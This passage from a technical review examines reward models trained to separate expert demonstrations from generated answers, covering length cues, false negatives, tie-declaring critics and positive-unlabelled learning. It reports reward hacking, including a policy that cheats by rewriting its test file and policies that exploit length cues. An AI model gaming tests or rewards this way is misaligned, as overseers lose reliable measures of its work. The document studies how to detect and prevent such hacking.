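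So stronger generators can leave source cues too, and fine-tuning the generator first does not make a frozen reward safe. The cue also doesn't have to be obvious in the training data. When Ye and colleagues trained five models with fine-tuning alone, each model's outputs averaged between 318 and 329 tokens on the main test set, almost the same as the expert's.

A small weight on a cue can matter because the policy can move a long way along it. In the two-feature example, training with a KL penalty moves the policy along each feature by the reward's weight divided by β. With β at 0.01, a weight of 0.2 on the cue moves the policy by 20 standard deviations, and a weight of 0.6 on quality would, in theory, improve its answers by 60. No real model can improve its answers that much, but it can easily keep making them longer if the cue is length.

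In their main method, Ye and colleagues update the reward model alongside the policy, and they saw no runaway growth in answer length during training. But the final answers averaged 372 to 439 tokens on the main test set, 13% to 33% longer than the expert's. They also chose which saved models to report partly by whether the answers had an acceptable length, which may be some of the reason the reported answers weren't longer. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) builds on this method and keeps some comparisons across updates to stabilise the reward.

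### When the classifier wins too easily

Easy negatives can also limit a policy's improvement without causing runaway behaviour. Ye and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter policy, so the first negatives came from the original instruction-tuned model. The average score GPT-4o gave the final policy fell from 50.8 to 49.7 on the main test set and from 50.0 to 49.7 on three others. They attribute this to the reward model separating expert demonstrations from negatives too easily early in training. However, the policy also started out worse at the task, which could by itself explain the drop.

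They also found that a larger reward model didn't help. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, increasing the reward model from 3 to 7 billion parameters lowered the score on the main test set from 48.9 to 47.8. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, increasing it from 7 to 14 billion lowered the score from 50.8 to 50.5. A larger reward model can presumably use more features to tell the sources apart, though these experiments don't show which ones it used.

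Some developers limit how often they update the classifier. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to accompany live melodies with chords. After a short warm-up, they updated the classifier only when the policy's average reward, −log(1 − D), had recently been above 1. A reward of 1 corresponds to a D of about 0.63, which means the classifier rates the policy's chords as more likely real than generated.

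### Limiting what the classifier can see

Developers can also hide the cue from the classifier. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this on story writing in *Right in the Right Way*, which introduced VARL. VARL multiplies a task reward by the classifier's D. In this test, the task reward came from a language model that compared each story with a human one. When the classifier read whole stories, it relied heavily on length. The length of the policy's stories swung widely during training, and the task reward was lower than when length was hidden. They retrained the classifier throughout, so retraining alone wasn't enough to control length.

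They then had another language model describe each story's plot, style and tone, and gave the classifier only these descriptions. Training became steadier and the task reward rose. In the main experiment, which used the descriptions, the policy's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%.

Wiliński and colleagues left length out of an earlier version of PARED. The classifier became slightly worse at recognising the expert, with a pooled AUC of 0.849 instead of 0.875, but its choice in best-of-16 won 63.4% of comparisons instead of 58.2%. This is the direction of change that the two-feature example predicts when a cue is removed. However, each win rate rests on only a few hundred decided comparisons, so chance could explain the difference, and the two versions may differ in other ways.

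Removing length had a much larger effect on reinforcement learning. Without length, policies that started from the SFT model beat the base model 83.7% of the time with a frozen classifier and 84.6% with refitting. With length included, the figures were 58.1% and 85.8%, though these came from a separate round of judging. The frozen classifier's AUC still ended at 0.426, meaning it again scored the policy above the expert more often than not, but this time the policy won 88.4% of direct comparisons with the SFT model it had started from.

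A crude cue can also be useful if it marks behaviour that developers want to remove. In another experiment by Damani and colleagues, a model had to solve arithmetic puzzles in code but could cheat by rewriting the file that tested its solution. The classifier received both files. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1% of answers, probably because rewritten test files had made the policy easy to recognise. When they instead trained SFT models on the test results alone, the models cheated in more than 96% of answers, even with a KL penalty. The classifier worked even though one in ten demonstrations also contained cheating.

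The choice of features also determines what the reward can depend on. In the egg example, the six-minute and ten-minute answers have the same length and topics, so PARED could tell them apart only if Gemma rated them differently. If Gemma can't judge boiling times, the classifier won't learn to from any number of demonstrations. If Gemma's ratings favour long answers, length can again affect the reward through those ratings.

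Wiliński and colleagues tested how much the classifier adds to the ratings by training other policies directly on the average of the two ratings. The table shows how often each policy beat the original instruction-tuned model of its family:

| Policy and starting model | Average of the two ratings | PARED, refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | 72.4% | 72.1% |
| Qwen, SFT | 73.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemma, base | 68.4% | 51.7% |
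| Gemma, SFT | 75.9% | 61.8% |

The classifier helped considerably in one case, made no real difference in another, and did worse than the plain ratings in both Gemma runs. These comparisons are made through a common opponent, which can mislead. In the earlier version of PARED, a policy trained from the base model beat the base model 84.6% of the time and the SFT model beat it 81.1% of the time, but the policy won only 31.7% of direct comparisons with the SFT model. For Qwen, judged quality improved in the refitted run from the SFT model even though the overall distance between the policy's features and the expert's roughly tripled.

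Even when a classifier's input contains everything needed to judge correctness, it may learn an easier feature instead. Damani and colleagues trained a model to repair faulty Python programs and gave the classifier the problem, the faulty program and the proposed repair. Before training, about half of the policy's repairs were correct. If the human repairs all pass their tests, a classifier that used only correctness would have an AUC of 0.75. But a policy trained only on the classifier's reward learned to make small, human-looking edits without becoming more accurate. Accuracy rose to 65% only when they multiplied the classifier's reward by the result of the tests.

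## What goes wrong when negatives are almost as good as the expert?

In the program-repair experiment, about half of the policy's repairs were correct before training began, but the classifier was trained on all of them as negatives. This mislabelling becomes more common as the generator improves. Two other faults come with it, and all three can occur with the egg prompt.

The quality gap may be too small to measure. Suppose the expert recommends six minutes in 90% of its answers and the generator does so in 88%. With 200 answers from each, there is about a one in four chance that the generator's sample contains more good advice than the expert's, and the reward model would then learn to prefer the bad advice. The gap reaches twice its standard error at roughly 2,000 answers from each.

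When negatives are almost as good as the expert's answers, the only differences left may be ones that show which source wrote each answer. If the expert and the generator recommend cooking an egg for six minutes equally often, but the expert always writes "six" and the generator always writes "6", a reward model can separate their answers perfectly without learning anything about how long to cook an egg.

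A negative may also be better than the demonstration it is paired with. For example, in one answer out of a hundred, the expert recommends ten minutes when six would be better. The SFT model will often answer the same prompt with six, and training then lowers the score of the better answer.

More data can help with sampling noise and reversed pairs, but it would only make the reward model more certain about "six" and "6".

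### A critic that can declare a tie

Cai and colleagues first saw signs of trouble with a simpler version of RARO. RARO's critic is a language model that reasons in writing before giving a verdict. In the simpler version, it read one answer and labelled it "expert" or "policy". The critic earned a reward of 1 for a correct label, and the policy earned 1 whenever the critic labelled its answer "expert".

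As the policy approaches the expert, the critic has fewer differences by which to tell their answers apart, and at parity it does no better than chance. Each of the policy's answers then gets a reward of 0 or 1 at random, and GRPO pushes the policy towards the answers that happened to get 1 and away from the rest. In training, the policy's reward had a much higher variance with this critic than with the one that replaced it.

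The replacement sees an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question. It can name one of them as the expert's or declare a tie. These are the rewards for the two tasks with checkable answers:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Names the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Names the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

A critic that picks correctly with probability p gets an average reward of p. Declaring a tie gets 0.55, so it is better only when p is below 0.55. A critic that can't distinguish the answers at all would average 0.5 by guessing, so it does better by declaring a tie. When the critic declares a tie for every answer in a group, each answer gets a reward of 0.6. None is above average, so the policy doesn't change.

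On the third task, writing poems, the critic's reward for a tie was only 0.5. Guessing earns at least that much, so the critic gains nothing by choosing a tie. This may have contributed to the oscillating rewards that Cai and colleagues saw on this task. They compare the oscillation to the training of image generators, where a powerful classifier can overfit to temporary artefacts.

They removed one component at a time from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems:

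| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% |
| Separate models as critic and policy | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic gives its verdict without reasoning | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

Half of the critic's pairs come from the replay buffer, which stores past answers. Without the buffer, the critic's reward began to swing severely after about 300 steps, apparently because the policy cycled through tricks that the critic no longer detected.

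Each accuracy has a standard error of 1.9 points, which accounts for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs. The 2.7-point difference from the tie option is therefore weak evidence, and the 4.4-point difference from comparing two answers is somewhat stronger. The exact tie rewards seem to matter little. Validation accuracy stayed between 40.2% and 42.0% when the critic's tie reward varied from 0.52 to 0.60 or the policy's from 0.2 to 0.6.

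### Results on three tasks

In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the demonstrations. The demonstrations for poetry are published poems. GPT-5 judged whether the policy's poem was better than the published one. "Before training" refers to instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. The last column comes from reinforcement learning with an automatic answer checker, which poetry doesn't have.

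| Task and model size | Before training | SFT | RARO | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 1.5B | 0.0% | 2.3% | 7.8% | – |
| Poetry, 3B | 0.0% | 2.3% | 17.2% | – |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

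On DeepMath, RARO's lead over the best alternative without a checker grew with model size, from 3.6 to 6.0 to 8.2 points. Its critic could also rank answers by the same author, which PARED's classifier did poorly. Using the 7B critic to choose among 16 of the policy's own answers to each DeepMath problem, in a knockout tournament, raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%.

So the comparison works, and the tie option removes random rewards when the critic can't tell which answer is the expert's. But the critic can still exploit source cues, because any cue that identifies the expert more than 55% of the time gives it a higher expected reward than a tie, even if the two answers are equally good. The tie option doesn't fix false negatives either. If the critic can tell that the policy's answer is better but also that the policy wrote it, it still gets the reward by choosing the expert's answer.

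A critic can return a tie even when one answer is better. The critic that gave verdicts without reasoning eventually returned only ties, while the policy still failed most problems. Even with reasoning, about 70% of verdicts were ties after roughly the first 150 steps, though the final policy solved only 41.3% of the test problems. If the training problems were about as hard, at least four in ten of those ties involved a wrong answer.

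Developers can also limit noise by changing how a score becomes a reward. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had a language model propose and recombine formulas for this step, and tested them on simulated control tasks and simple video games. The best formula turns a log ratio x into a reward of 0.5 × σ(x) × (tanh(x) + 1). At x = −2, which they associate with nearly random behaviour, GAIL's usual reward is 0.13 and the new one is 0.002. In the game they used for the search, the new reward raised returns by 12.5% over GAIL. However, near-expert answers have log ratios around zero, where the new reward has a slope of 0.375, compared with 0.5 for GAIL's, so most of the noise there would still reach the policy.

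### How often is a negative as good as the demonstration?

If the demonstrations are correct, the accuracies in the results table roughly measure the share of false negatives. About 41% of the SFT model's answers would be false negatives on Countdown, and 36% to 42% on DeepMath. By the end of RARO's training, 54% of the policy's answers would be false negatives on Countdown, and up to 58% on DeepMath.

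These figures come from test problems. The share is probably higher on prompts the SFT model saw during fine-tuning, because it may have memorised some of the answers.

The table suggests that 2% to 6% of the SFT models' poems are better than the published ones, rising to 8% to 25% after RARO. These figures depend on GPT-5's judgements and exclude poems that are only as good as the published ones. In Zeng and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the equivalent figure was 24% for a fine-tuned policy.

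How often a negative is actually correct depends on the task as much as on the generator. On Countdown, fine-tuning the generator raised the rate from 2% to 41%. On DeepMath, the 7B model produced slightly more correct answers before fine-tuning than after, so using the earlier model to supply negatives would not have avoided false negatives.

Some false negatives are harmless. The DeepMath demonstrations contain only a final answer, so a correct negative is often identical to the demonstration. Both get the same score, and their gradients cancel. On Countdown, several expressions can make 24, so a correct negative usually differs from the demonstration, and training lowers its score.

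### What false negatives cost

In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), Żołna, Saharia and colleagues report one of the few experiments that remove the false negatives and change nothing else. They used GAIL to train an agent in a small grid world to follow instructions such as "go to the yellow key". Here, a false negative is an episode in which the agent succeeds.

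To measure the harm, the researchers used the environment's success signal to delete successful episodes from the negatives. The agent never received this signal as a reward. With about 2,000 demonstrations of going to a named object, ordinary GAIL succeeded 52.3% of the time and the filtered version 99.5%. Plain supervised imitation, which trains no classifier, reached 67.3%, so it did better than GAIL with false negatives. On a harder task, placing one object next to another, filtering raised success from 26.9% to 66.7%. But with 125,000 demonstrations of the easier task, ordinary GAIL reached 98.7%.

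The filter gives the classifier information about success that a developer with only demonstrations wouldn't have, so it helps diagnose the problem but isn't a practical fix. To fix the problem, Żołna and colleagues paired each of the agent's episodes with an instruction for a different task, which the episode almost certainly failed. Together with a second classifier that detects unfinished episodes, this gave 98.9% on the easier task and 98.2% on the harder one. The equivalent for a language model would be a good answer to the wrong prompt, which a reward model could reject by topic alone.

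They argue that the damage occurs because, once the agent often succeeds, the classifier can no longer identify the expert by success and must find quirks of the demonstrations that have nothing to do with the task. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, observed this directly with a simulated robot arm that had to lift an object. GAIL's classifier kept recognising its training demonstrations but recognised fewer and fewer new ones, a sign that it was memorising.

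### Treating the generator's answers as unlabelled

Xu and Denil's remedy is to stop calling the generator's answers negatives. They treat them as an unlabelled mixture in which a share η is good, and train the classifier to separate good from bad. The average of any quantity over the generator's answers is then

η × its average over the good ones + (1 − η) × its average over the bad ones.

Nobody knows which answers are good, but if demonstrations resemble them, the demonstrations can stand in for them. Subtracting their part leaves an estimate for the bad answers alone. Training minimises

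η × mean of −log D over demonstrations + max(−s, B),

where B = mean of −log(1 − D) over the generator's answers − η × mean of −log(1 − D) over demonstrations,

and s is a small allowance for random variation between batches. B estimates the loss on the bad answers, which can't truly be negative. But a network that memorises the demonstrations can make the estimate negative. With η at 0.5, a D of 0.99 for every demonstration and 0.01 for every generator answer, B is about −2.3. The maximum in the formula means that the classifier gains nothing by lowering B beyond −s.

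Without that limit, an answer contributes ηE log D + (G − ηE) log(1 − D) to the negated objective, so the best D is ηE/G, capped at 1. In the egg example with η at 0.5, the SFT model's six-minute answer gets 0.75 and its ten-minute answer gets 0.017, compared with 0.60 and 0.03 from an ordinary classifier. Both values of D rise with E/G, so a perfect classifier of either kind ranks answers in the same order, except that the new one ties all answers at the cap. The benefit must therefore come from how real classifiers train on limited data.

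That benefit was large in two of Xu and Denil's three simulated tasks, lifting and block stacking. Every method learned the third, walking. In lifting, the version with unlabelled data came close to the expert and learned faster than GAIL. In block stacking, it beat GAIL by a wide margin but fell short of the best possible performance. Its classifier kept recognising new demonstrations throughout training.

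The method needs a value for η. In the lifting task, the classifier labeled nearly everything a failure when η was too low and nearly everything a success when it was too high. A value of 0.5 worked best. Xu and Denil kept η fixed during training, although they point out that the true share rises as the policy improves. A follow-up, *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), also used 0.5 throughout.

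By the rates above, 0.5 would be about right for Countdown late in training, but more than eight times too high for the 7B SFT model's poems. A developer could estimate η by judging a sample of answers. With 100 answers, the standard error is about five percentage points for a share near 40%. Judging the sample takes some of the work that training from demonstrations was meant to avoid, but far less than labelling a whole dataset.

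The assumption that demonstrations resemble the generator's good answers is harder to satisfy. If the expert always writes "six" and the generator always writes "6", the generator's correct answers don't resemble the demonstrations. Xu and Denil note that their loss encourages the classifier to accept some share of the unlabelled examples, but which ones it accepts depends on its own tendencies. They tested a visible cue by giving the surrounding objects different shapes in the expert's scenes and the policy's, and the unlabelled version still outperformed the ordinary one. Cues in text may be harder to ignore.

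*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) applies the idea to language models but doesn't use Xu and Denil's loss. The small model writes several answers to a prompt, then scores them itself, calibrating against a known good answer. Training moves its probabilities towards those scores. No answer counts as a negative merely because the small model wrote it. But the method relies on the small model to score answers well and has no separate reward model, so it doesn't test whether Xu and Denil's loss would improve a reward model.

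### Pairs that grow too alike

Similar answers weaken training even when their labels are right, because their gradients nearly cancel despite the pair's large weight.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) studies this in models that write several answers, score them, and train with DPO on the best and the worst. Over four rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the gap between the chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold according to an outside judge, GPT-4o-mini. The model's representations of the two answers also grew more similar. The paper proves that the difference between the two answers' gradients is at most a constant times the distance between their representations, so it is zero when the representations are identical.

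"Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models" proposes using older, weaker negatives. The rejected answer comes from the initial supervised fine-tuned model whenever that model's worst answer scores below the current model's worst. The chosen answer comes from a temporary model trained one step ahead if that model's best answer scores higher than the current model's best. With this method, a Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, was 29.44%, compared with 19.69% for ordinary self-rewarding with a similar amount of computation. The method changes both the chosen and rejected answers, so this comparison doesn't show how much the older negatives contributed. The setting also differs from training on expert demonstrations, because the model writes the chosen answers too, whereas demonstrations stay fixed as the policy approaches their quality.

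Cai and colleagues ran a version with demonstrations. They started from the SFT models and ran three rounds of DPO, each time pairing every demonstration with a new answer from the policy:

| Task | SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 40.7% | 40.4% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 42.3% | 36.9% | 36.5% | 32.8% |

About two fifths of the first round's negatives were probably correct, which could explain part of the decline. But DPO has another weakness, which *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) describes for SPIN, a method that uses the same kind of pairs and generates the negatives with the policy's previous version. SPIN's implicit reward for an answer is the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed since that version. Suppose the demonstration's probability rises from 1% to 2% while the negative's falls from 40% to 38%. The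 demonstration now has the higher reward, but the policy is still 19 times as likely to write the negative.

*SPACE* (2025) uses separate terms for demonstrations and generated answers instead of training on the gap between them, and proves that this converges stably to the demonstrations' distribution. This addresses the optimisation problem but doesn't help where the policy's answer is better than the demonstration.

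### Can training simply stop there?

If the negatives come from the policy itself, a weak signal may only mean that the policy has caught up with the expert and training can end. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) partly supports this view by showing that SPIN and related methods are forms of imitation learning, so the demonstrations limit what they can achieve. A signal that fades when the policy reaches that limit would do no harm.

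The reply doesn't cover a frozen reward model trained with negatives from another strong model. The policy may be much weaker than both that model and the expert, and it still needs a reward that can distinguish its own good answers from its bad ones.

Even when the policy is the generator, the damage can start long before parity. In the grid world, ordinary GAIL stopped improving while nearly half of its episodes still failed, but removing the false negatives raised success to 99.5% with the same demonstrations. The policy also matches the expert on some prompts before others. When the 7B policy trained with RARO solved 57.5% of DeepMath problems, most of its answers would have been false negatives, while the rest were still wrong and worth learning from. Training with an answer checker reached 66.2% from the same starting model, so the policy still had room to improve.

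A developer also can't rely on the classifier to show when to stop training. A critic that always declares a tie may be judging a policy that has matched the expert, or it may be unable to tell the policy's answers from the expert's, as the critic without reasoning was. Training for too long can also make the policy worse, as when DPO on Countdown lost eight points between its first and second rounds. Cai and colleagues used validation scores to choose which saved model to report, and on Countdown and DeepMath they computed those scores with the answer checker. A developer with an outside measure like this can stop before the decline, but the measure has to cover the kinds of prompts on which the policy is still behind the expert.

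## Which generator gives the best reward model in direct comparisons?

In Sun and van der Schaar's 2024 experiments, answers from a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations (the SFT model) made slightly worse negatives than the base model's answers, even though the SFT model seems a natural middle ground between negatives that are too easy and negatives that are too close to the expert. Best-of-N selection with a reward model trained on either set of negatives lowered the scores of the chosen answers. A third reward model, trained without any demonstrations, did much better.

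### The experiment

The prompts came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences about chatbot answers. Its Harmless part consists largely of dialogues in which a user might draw out something harmful, and its Helpful part consists largely of ordinary requests. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations by completing the dialogues. Its content filter blocked about 40% of the 42,500 Harmless training prompts, leaving 25,600 demonstrations, but let through 42,700 of the 43,800 Helpful prompts.

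The policy was GPT-2 for Harmless and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma for Helpful. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and was trained only on raw text. Gemma comes in a raw-text version and an instruction-tuned one, and the paper's description of its base models doesn't specify which version was used.

Sun and van der Schaar trained one reward model on each of three datasets, plus a fourth on the human preference labels that come with HH-RLHF. Each reward model then chose among N answers from the SFT model. To score the results, they used a public reward model that had no part in the training. The win rate is how often the chosen answer scored higher than one written without random sampling. These are the figures for Harmless:

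| Positives | Negatives | Win rate, N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 50 | Mean score, N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Base model's answers | 40.1% | 31.1% | 19.3% | 1.33 |
| Demonstrations | SFT model's answers | 39.9% | 28.4% | 16.7% | 1.31 |
| SFT model's answers | Base model's answers | 59.4% | 75.2% | 80.5% | 2.33 |
| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | 56.5% | 71.0% | 73.5% | 2.06 |

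On Helpful, too, the reward model trained on SFT answers against base answers came out ahead of the two that used demonstrations.

The two reward models that used demonstrations chose worse answers the more candidates they had, although more candidates should help or at worst do nothing. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean for N = 2, and 2.25 for N = 50. Dividing the change in mean score between N = 2 and N = 50 by the difference between those two values gives the change in an answer's score for each standard deviation of reward. It is +0.26 for SFT answers against base answers, +0.12 for human preferences, and −0.21 for both reward models that used demonstrations. Extrapolated to N = 1, all four lines give a score of about 1.8. They should agree there, because there is only one candidate to choose.

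So, by this scorer's measure of quality, the demonstration-based reward models ranked answers in the wrong order almost as consistently as the best reward model ranked them in the right order.

### What the comparison isolates

Only the first two rows of the table compare generators, because they have the same positives but different negatives. The base model's answers made slightly better negatives than the SFT model's. At N = 50, the win rate was 19.3% with the base model's negatives and 16.7% with the SFT model's, but the reported uncertainties were 2.3 and 1.4 points, so the difference is too small to settle which is better. The base model was also ahead at the other four values of N, but the results probably share reward models and candidate answers, which makes them much weaker evidence than five independent tests.

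The direction of the effect agrees with Sun and van der Schaar's prediction that negatives from the SFT model would make reward hacking more likely. But a developer can't do much with an effect of this size, since both reward models were useless for choosing among the SFT model's answers.

The first and third rows both use negatives from the same base model. Replacing GPT-4's demonstrations with the SFT model's answers as the positives raised the win rate at N = 50 from 19.3% to 80.5%. In this experiment, the source of the positives mattered far more than the source of the negatives.

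Sun and van der Schaar attribute the gap to heterogeneity, their term for the differences in wording and format between GPT-4 and GPT-2. That is plausible, but their design changes two things at once. SFT answers resemble base answers in style, and they are also the kind of answer that the reward model later has to rank. The experiment doesn't include a run with demonstrations from a larger, better model of the policy's own family, which would help separate the two explanations.

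It also leaves out two generators that developers might consider: a small model writing negatives for a stronger policy, and a strong model from another developer.

### Why the ranking might have come out backwards

Source cues alone don't fully explain a negative correlation. In the two-feature example, a large cue gap weakened the reward's correlation with quality but never reversed it. This holds even when cue and quality are correlated among one writer's answers. In that case, the best weights are the inverse of the covariance matrix times the gaps, so the reward's covariance with quality equals the quality gap, d_q. This covariance can be negative only if the negatives are better than the demonstrations.

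On Harmless, Sun and van der Schaar report that the SFT model scored higher on the test prompts than GPT-4, which wrote the demonstrations. If the same was true in training, most of the negatives in the second row were false negatives, and a reward model that fit the training labels perfectly would usually have preferred the worse answer. However, they also note that GPT-4's filter refused some of the harmful test prompts, which may have lowered its score. The training data leave out filtered prompts, so the training demonstrations may have been better than the test scores suggest.

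False negatives are a less likely explanation for the first row. GPT-2 without fine-tuning mostly continues text instead of answering requests, so its answers were probably worse than GPT-4's. The assumption that the candidates vary in the same way as the answers in the training data may fail there instead. The reward model learned from the base model's answers and GPT-4's, then had to rank answers from the SFT model, a fine-tuned GPT-2. Suppose that GPT-4 typically declines a request and then suggests something else the user could do. The suggestion might be a sign of quality among GPT-4's answers, but when the SFT model attempts one, it might contain harmful content.

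Length limits could also have played a part. For the evaluation, Sun and van der Schaar capped answers at the average length of the demonstrations, 48 tokens for Harmless and 128 for Helpful. If they used the same caps to generate training negatives, many negatives would break off mid-sentence, and a reward model could recognise GPT-4's answers by their complete endings. This cue would be much weaker between SFT and base answers, because both would break off.

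With perfect classifiers, the reward in the first row is the sum of the rewards in the second row, log(expert / SFT model), and the third row, log(SFT model / base model). The third row's reward ranks answers well, but the first row's ranks them as badly as the second row's. That would happen if log(expert / SFT model) varied so much more between answers than the other term that it largely determined the ranking.

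In the egg example, this term carried all the information about cooking times, and the other rewarded only fluency. Which term is useful depends on what fine-tuning leaves uncorrected. A capable SFT model may copy the expert's style but still get some facts wrong, so the term contains the facts. GPT-2 can't copy GPT-4 closely, so the term probably reflects mostly other features of GPT-4's writing.

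### The winning reward contains only what fine-tuning changed

Both sources in the third dataset are models whose probabilities anyone with the weights can compute, so the perfect reward doesn't need a classifier. It is

r(x, y) = log(SFT model's probability of y) − log(base model's probability of y).

Sun and van der Schaar tried this version on Harmless too. It chose slightly better answers than the trained classifier, with a win rate of 83.5% against 80.5% at N = 50, though the reported uncertainties overlap. It also uses more memory, because it requires two extra language models, while the classifier needs only a small addition to one.

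The formula also makes it clear how this reward could improve on the SFT model when it has no other source of information. Its average over a policy's answers equals

KL(policy ‖ base model) − KL(policy ‖ SFT model),

so maximising it moves the policy away from the base model while keeping it near the SFT model. In effect, it continues in the direction in which fine-tuning had already moved.

For the egg prompt, the SFT model advises six minutes 60% of the time and ten minutes 30%. If a raw-text base model rarely answers and gives each piece of advice 1% of the time, the rewards are log 60, or 4.1, for six minutes and log 30, or 3.4, for ten. With the SFT model as the reference and β = 1, reinforcement learning would ideally raise the odds of six minutes over ten from 2 to 1 to 4 to 1. With β = 0.1, the odds would be about 2,000 to 1, far above the expert's 90 to 1. This is what Sun and van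 der Schaar mean when they argue that the method can do better than the demonstrations.

It can also do worse than the SFT model, because the reward further amplifies any mistake that fine-tuning amplified. Suppose the base model advises six minutes 1% of the time, as before, but ten minutes only 0.2%. Fine-tuning has now multiplied the probability of the bad advice by 150 and that of the good advice by 60, so ten minutes earns the higher reward, 5.0 against 4.1. At β = 1 the odds slightly favour ten minutes, and at β = 0.1 they favour it by about 4,800 to 1. The demonstrations could correct this, but they are no longer among the positives.

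### What GPT-4's verdicts add

Sun and van der Schaar also had GPT-4 compare answers. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and they counted a win only when both verdicts agreed. Here, "fine-tuning reward" means the answer best-of-N chose using the reward model trained on SFT answers against base answers, and "preference reward" means the answer it chose using the one trained on human labels.

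| Task | Comparison | Win | Tie | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Fine-tuning reward against SFT model | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Harmless | Preference reward against SFT model | 48.6% | 26.0% | 25.4% |
| Harmless | Fine-tuning reward against preference reward | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Helpful | Fine-tuning reward against SFT model | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Helpful | Preference reward against SFT model | 94.3% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
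| Helpful | Fine-tuning reward against preference reward | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

The preference reward did just as well as the fine-tuning reward's 93.2% on Helpful, so choosing among many Gemma answers with any sensible reward evidently beats taking a single one there. In the more informative direct comparison between the two rewards, the preference reward had a small lead on Helpful, while the fine-tuning reward won on Harmless. The fine-tuning reward used no human labels, so matching a reward model trained on them is still a good result.

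The verdicts have a serious gap for choosing a generator, though, because they don't cover either of the reward models that used demonstrations as positives. GPT-4 was also the expert, so it may favour answers that resemble its own, and both the SFT model and the fine-tuning reward push answers toward that resemblance.

It is also unclear how many candidates were used to get these wins. Sun and van der Schaar describe the chosen answers as about 10 nats from the SFT model. Best-of-N can move a policy by at most log N − (N − 1)/N nats. That limit is 5.9 nats for N = 1,000, the number of candidates they mention when describing running times. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 candidates per prompt.

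### The disagreement with SPIN

SPIN's first round uses the pairing in the second row of the results. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that SPIN then runs DPO on the pairs to update the policy directly, while the inverse-RL approach updates a reward model and then the policy. If the reward is written as a log ratio of policy probabilities, the inverse-RL approach reduces to SPIN.

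Sun and van der Schaar object that SPIN's policy can at best match the demonstrations. They also argue, citing their own best-of-N results, that a reward model trained on the same kind of pairs would pick up heterogeneity.

The first objection is sound but matters only if the policy can reach that point. The second is based on a reward model that was trained once, frozen, and used to rank answers. SPIN has no separate reward model and doesn't choose among several answers to the same prompt.

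Their own baselines suggest that how the pairs are used matters as much as the pairs themselves. They ran DPO with demonstrations as the preferred answers and the initial policy's answers as the rejected ones, which is the pairing in the first row. The public reward models scored the resulting policy higher on both tasks than one trained with DPO on human preferences. The same pairs that produced a harmful reward model for best-of-N were therefore good training data for a policy. This is probably because DPO can gain directly from the demonstrations by making them more probable, whatever the negatives contribute.

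Zeng and colleagues, who do train a separate reward model on such pairs, provide the more awkward evidence. Besides their summarisation experiment, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraChat, a set of general dialogues, and report that their method beat SPIN both as a reward model and as a way of training the policy. They tested the reward on held-out human preferences and on a public benchmark for reward models, and concluded that it could be used to judge the quality of answers outside its training data.

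That shouldn't happen if heterogeneity always ruined such a reward. Cai and colleagues' critic also ranked answers better than chance, as did PARED's classifier, though by a much smaller margin. All three experiments used larger policies than GPT-2. Both Zeng and colleagues and Cai and colleagues also kept retraining the reward as the policy changed, and Cai and colleagues' critic generated reasoning before its verdict. Any of these differences might explain the better results, and none of the experiments varies them together with the generator.

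Wiliński and colleagues come close to comparing generators in their DPO baselines. These baselines won 46.9% of judged comparisons when training started from the instruction-tuned model and 82.0% when it started from the SFT model. But the starting policy changed along with the negatives, and a better starting policy usually leads to a better final policy.

### Evidence from preference pairs

Research on preference data offers more controlled comparisons, but its positives aren't expert demonstrations. The two kinds of data are still closely related. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* notes that the likelihood of a demonstration compares it with every other possible answer, while a preference label compares two answers. If a prompt had only two possible answers, training on demonstrations and training on preferences would produce the same reward.

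*Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2023), the earliest of these studies, labels answers by their source, as training on demonstrations does. The researchers collected answers from raw LLaMA models of different sizes, with better and worse prompts, and trained a reward model on the assumption that a larger model with a better prompt writes the better answer. Human judges preferred the policy trained with this reward model to Alpaca, a model fine-tuned on text from an OpenAI model, 55.0% of the time.

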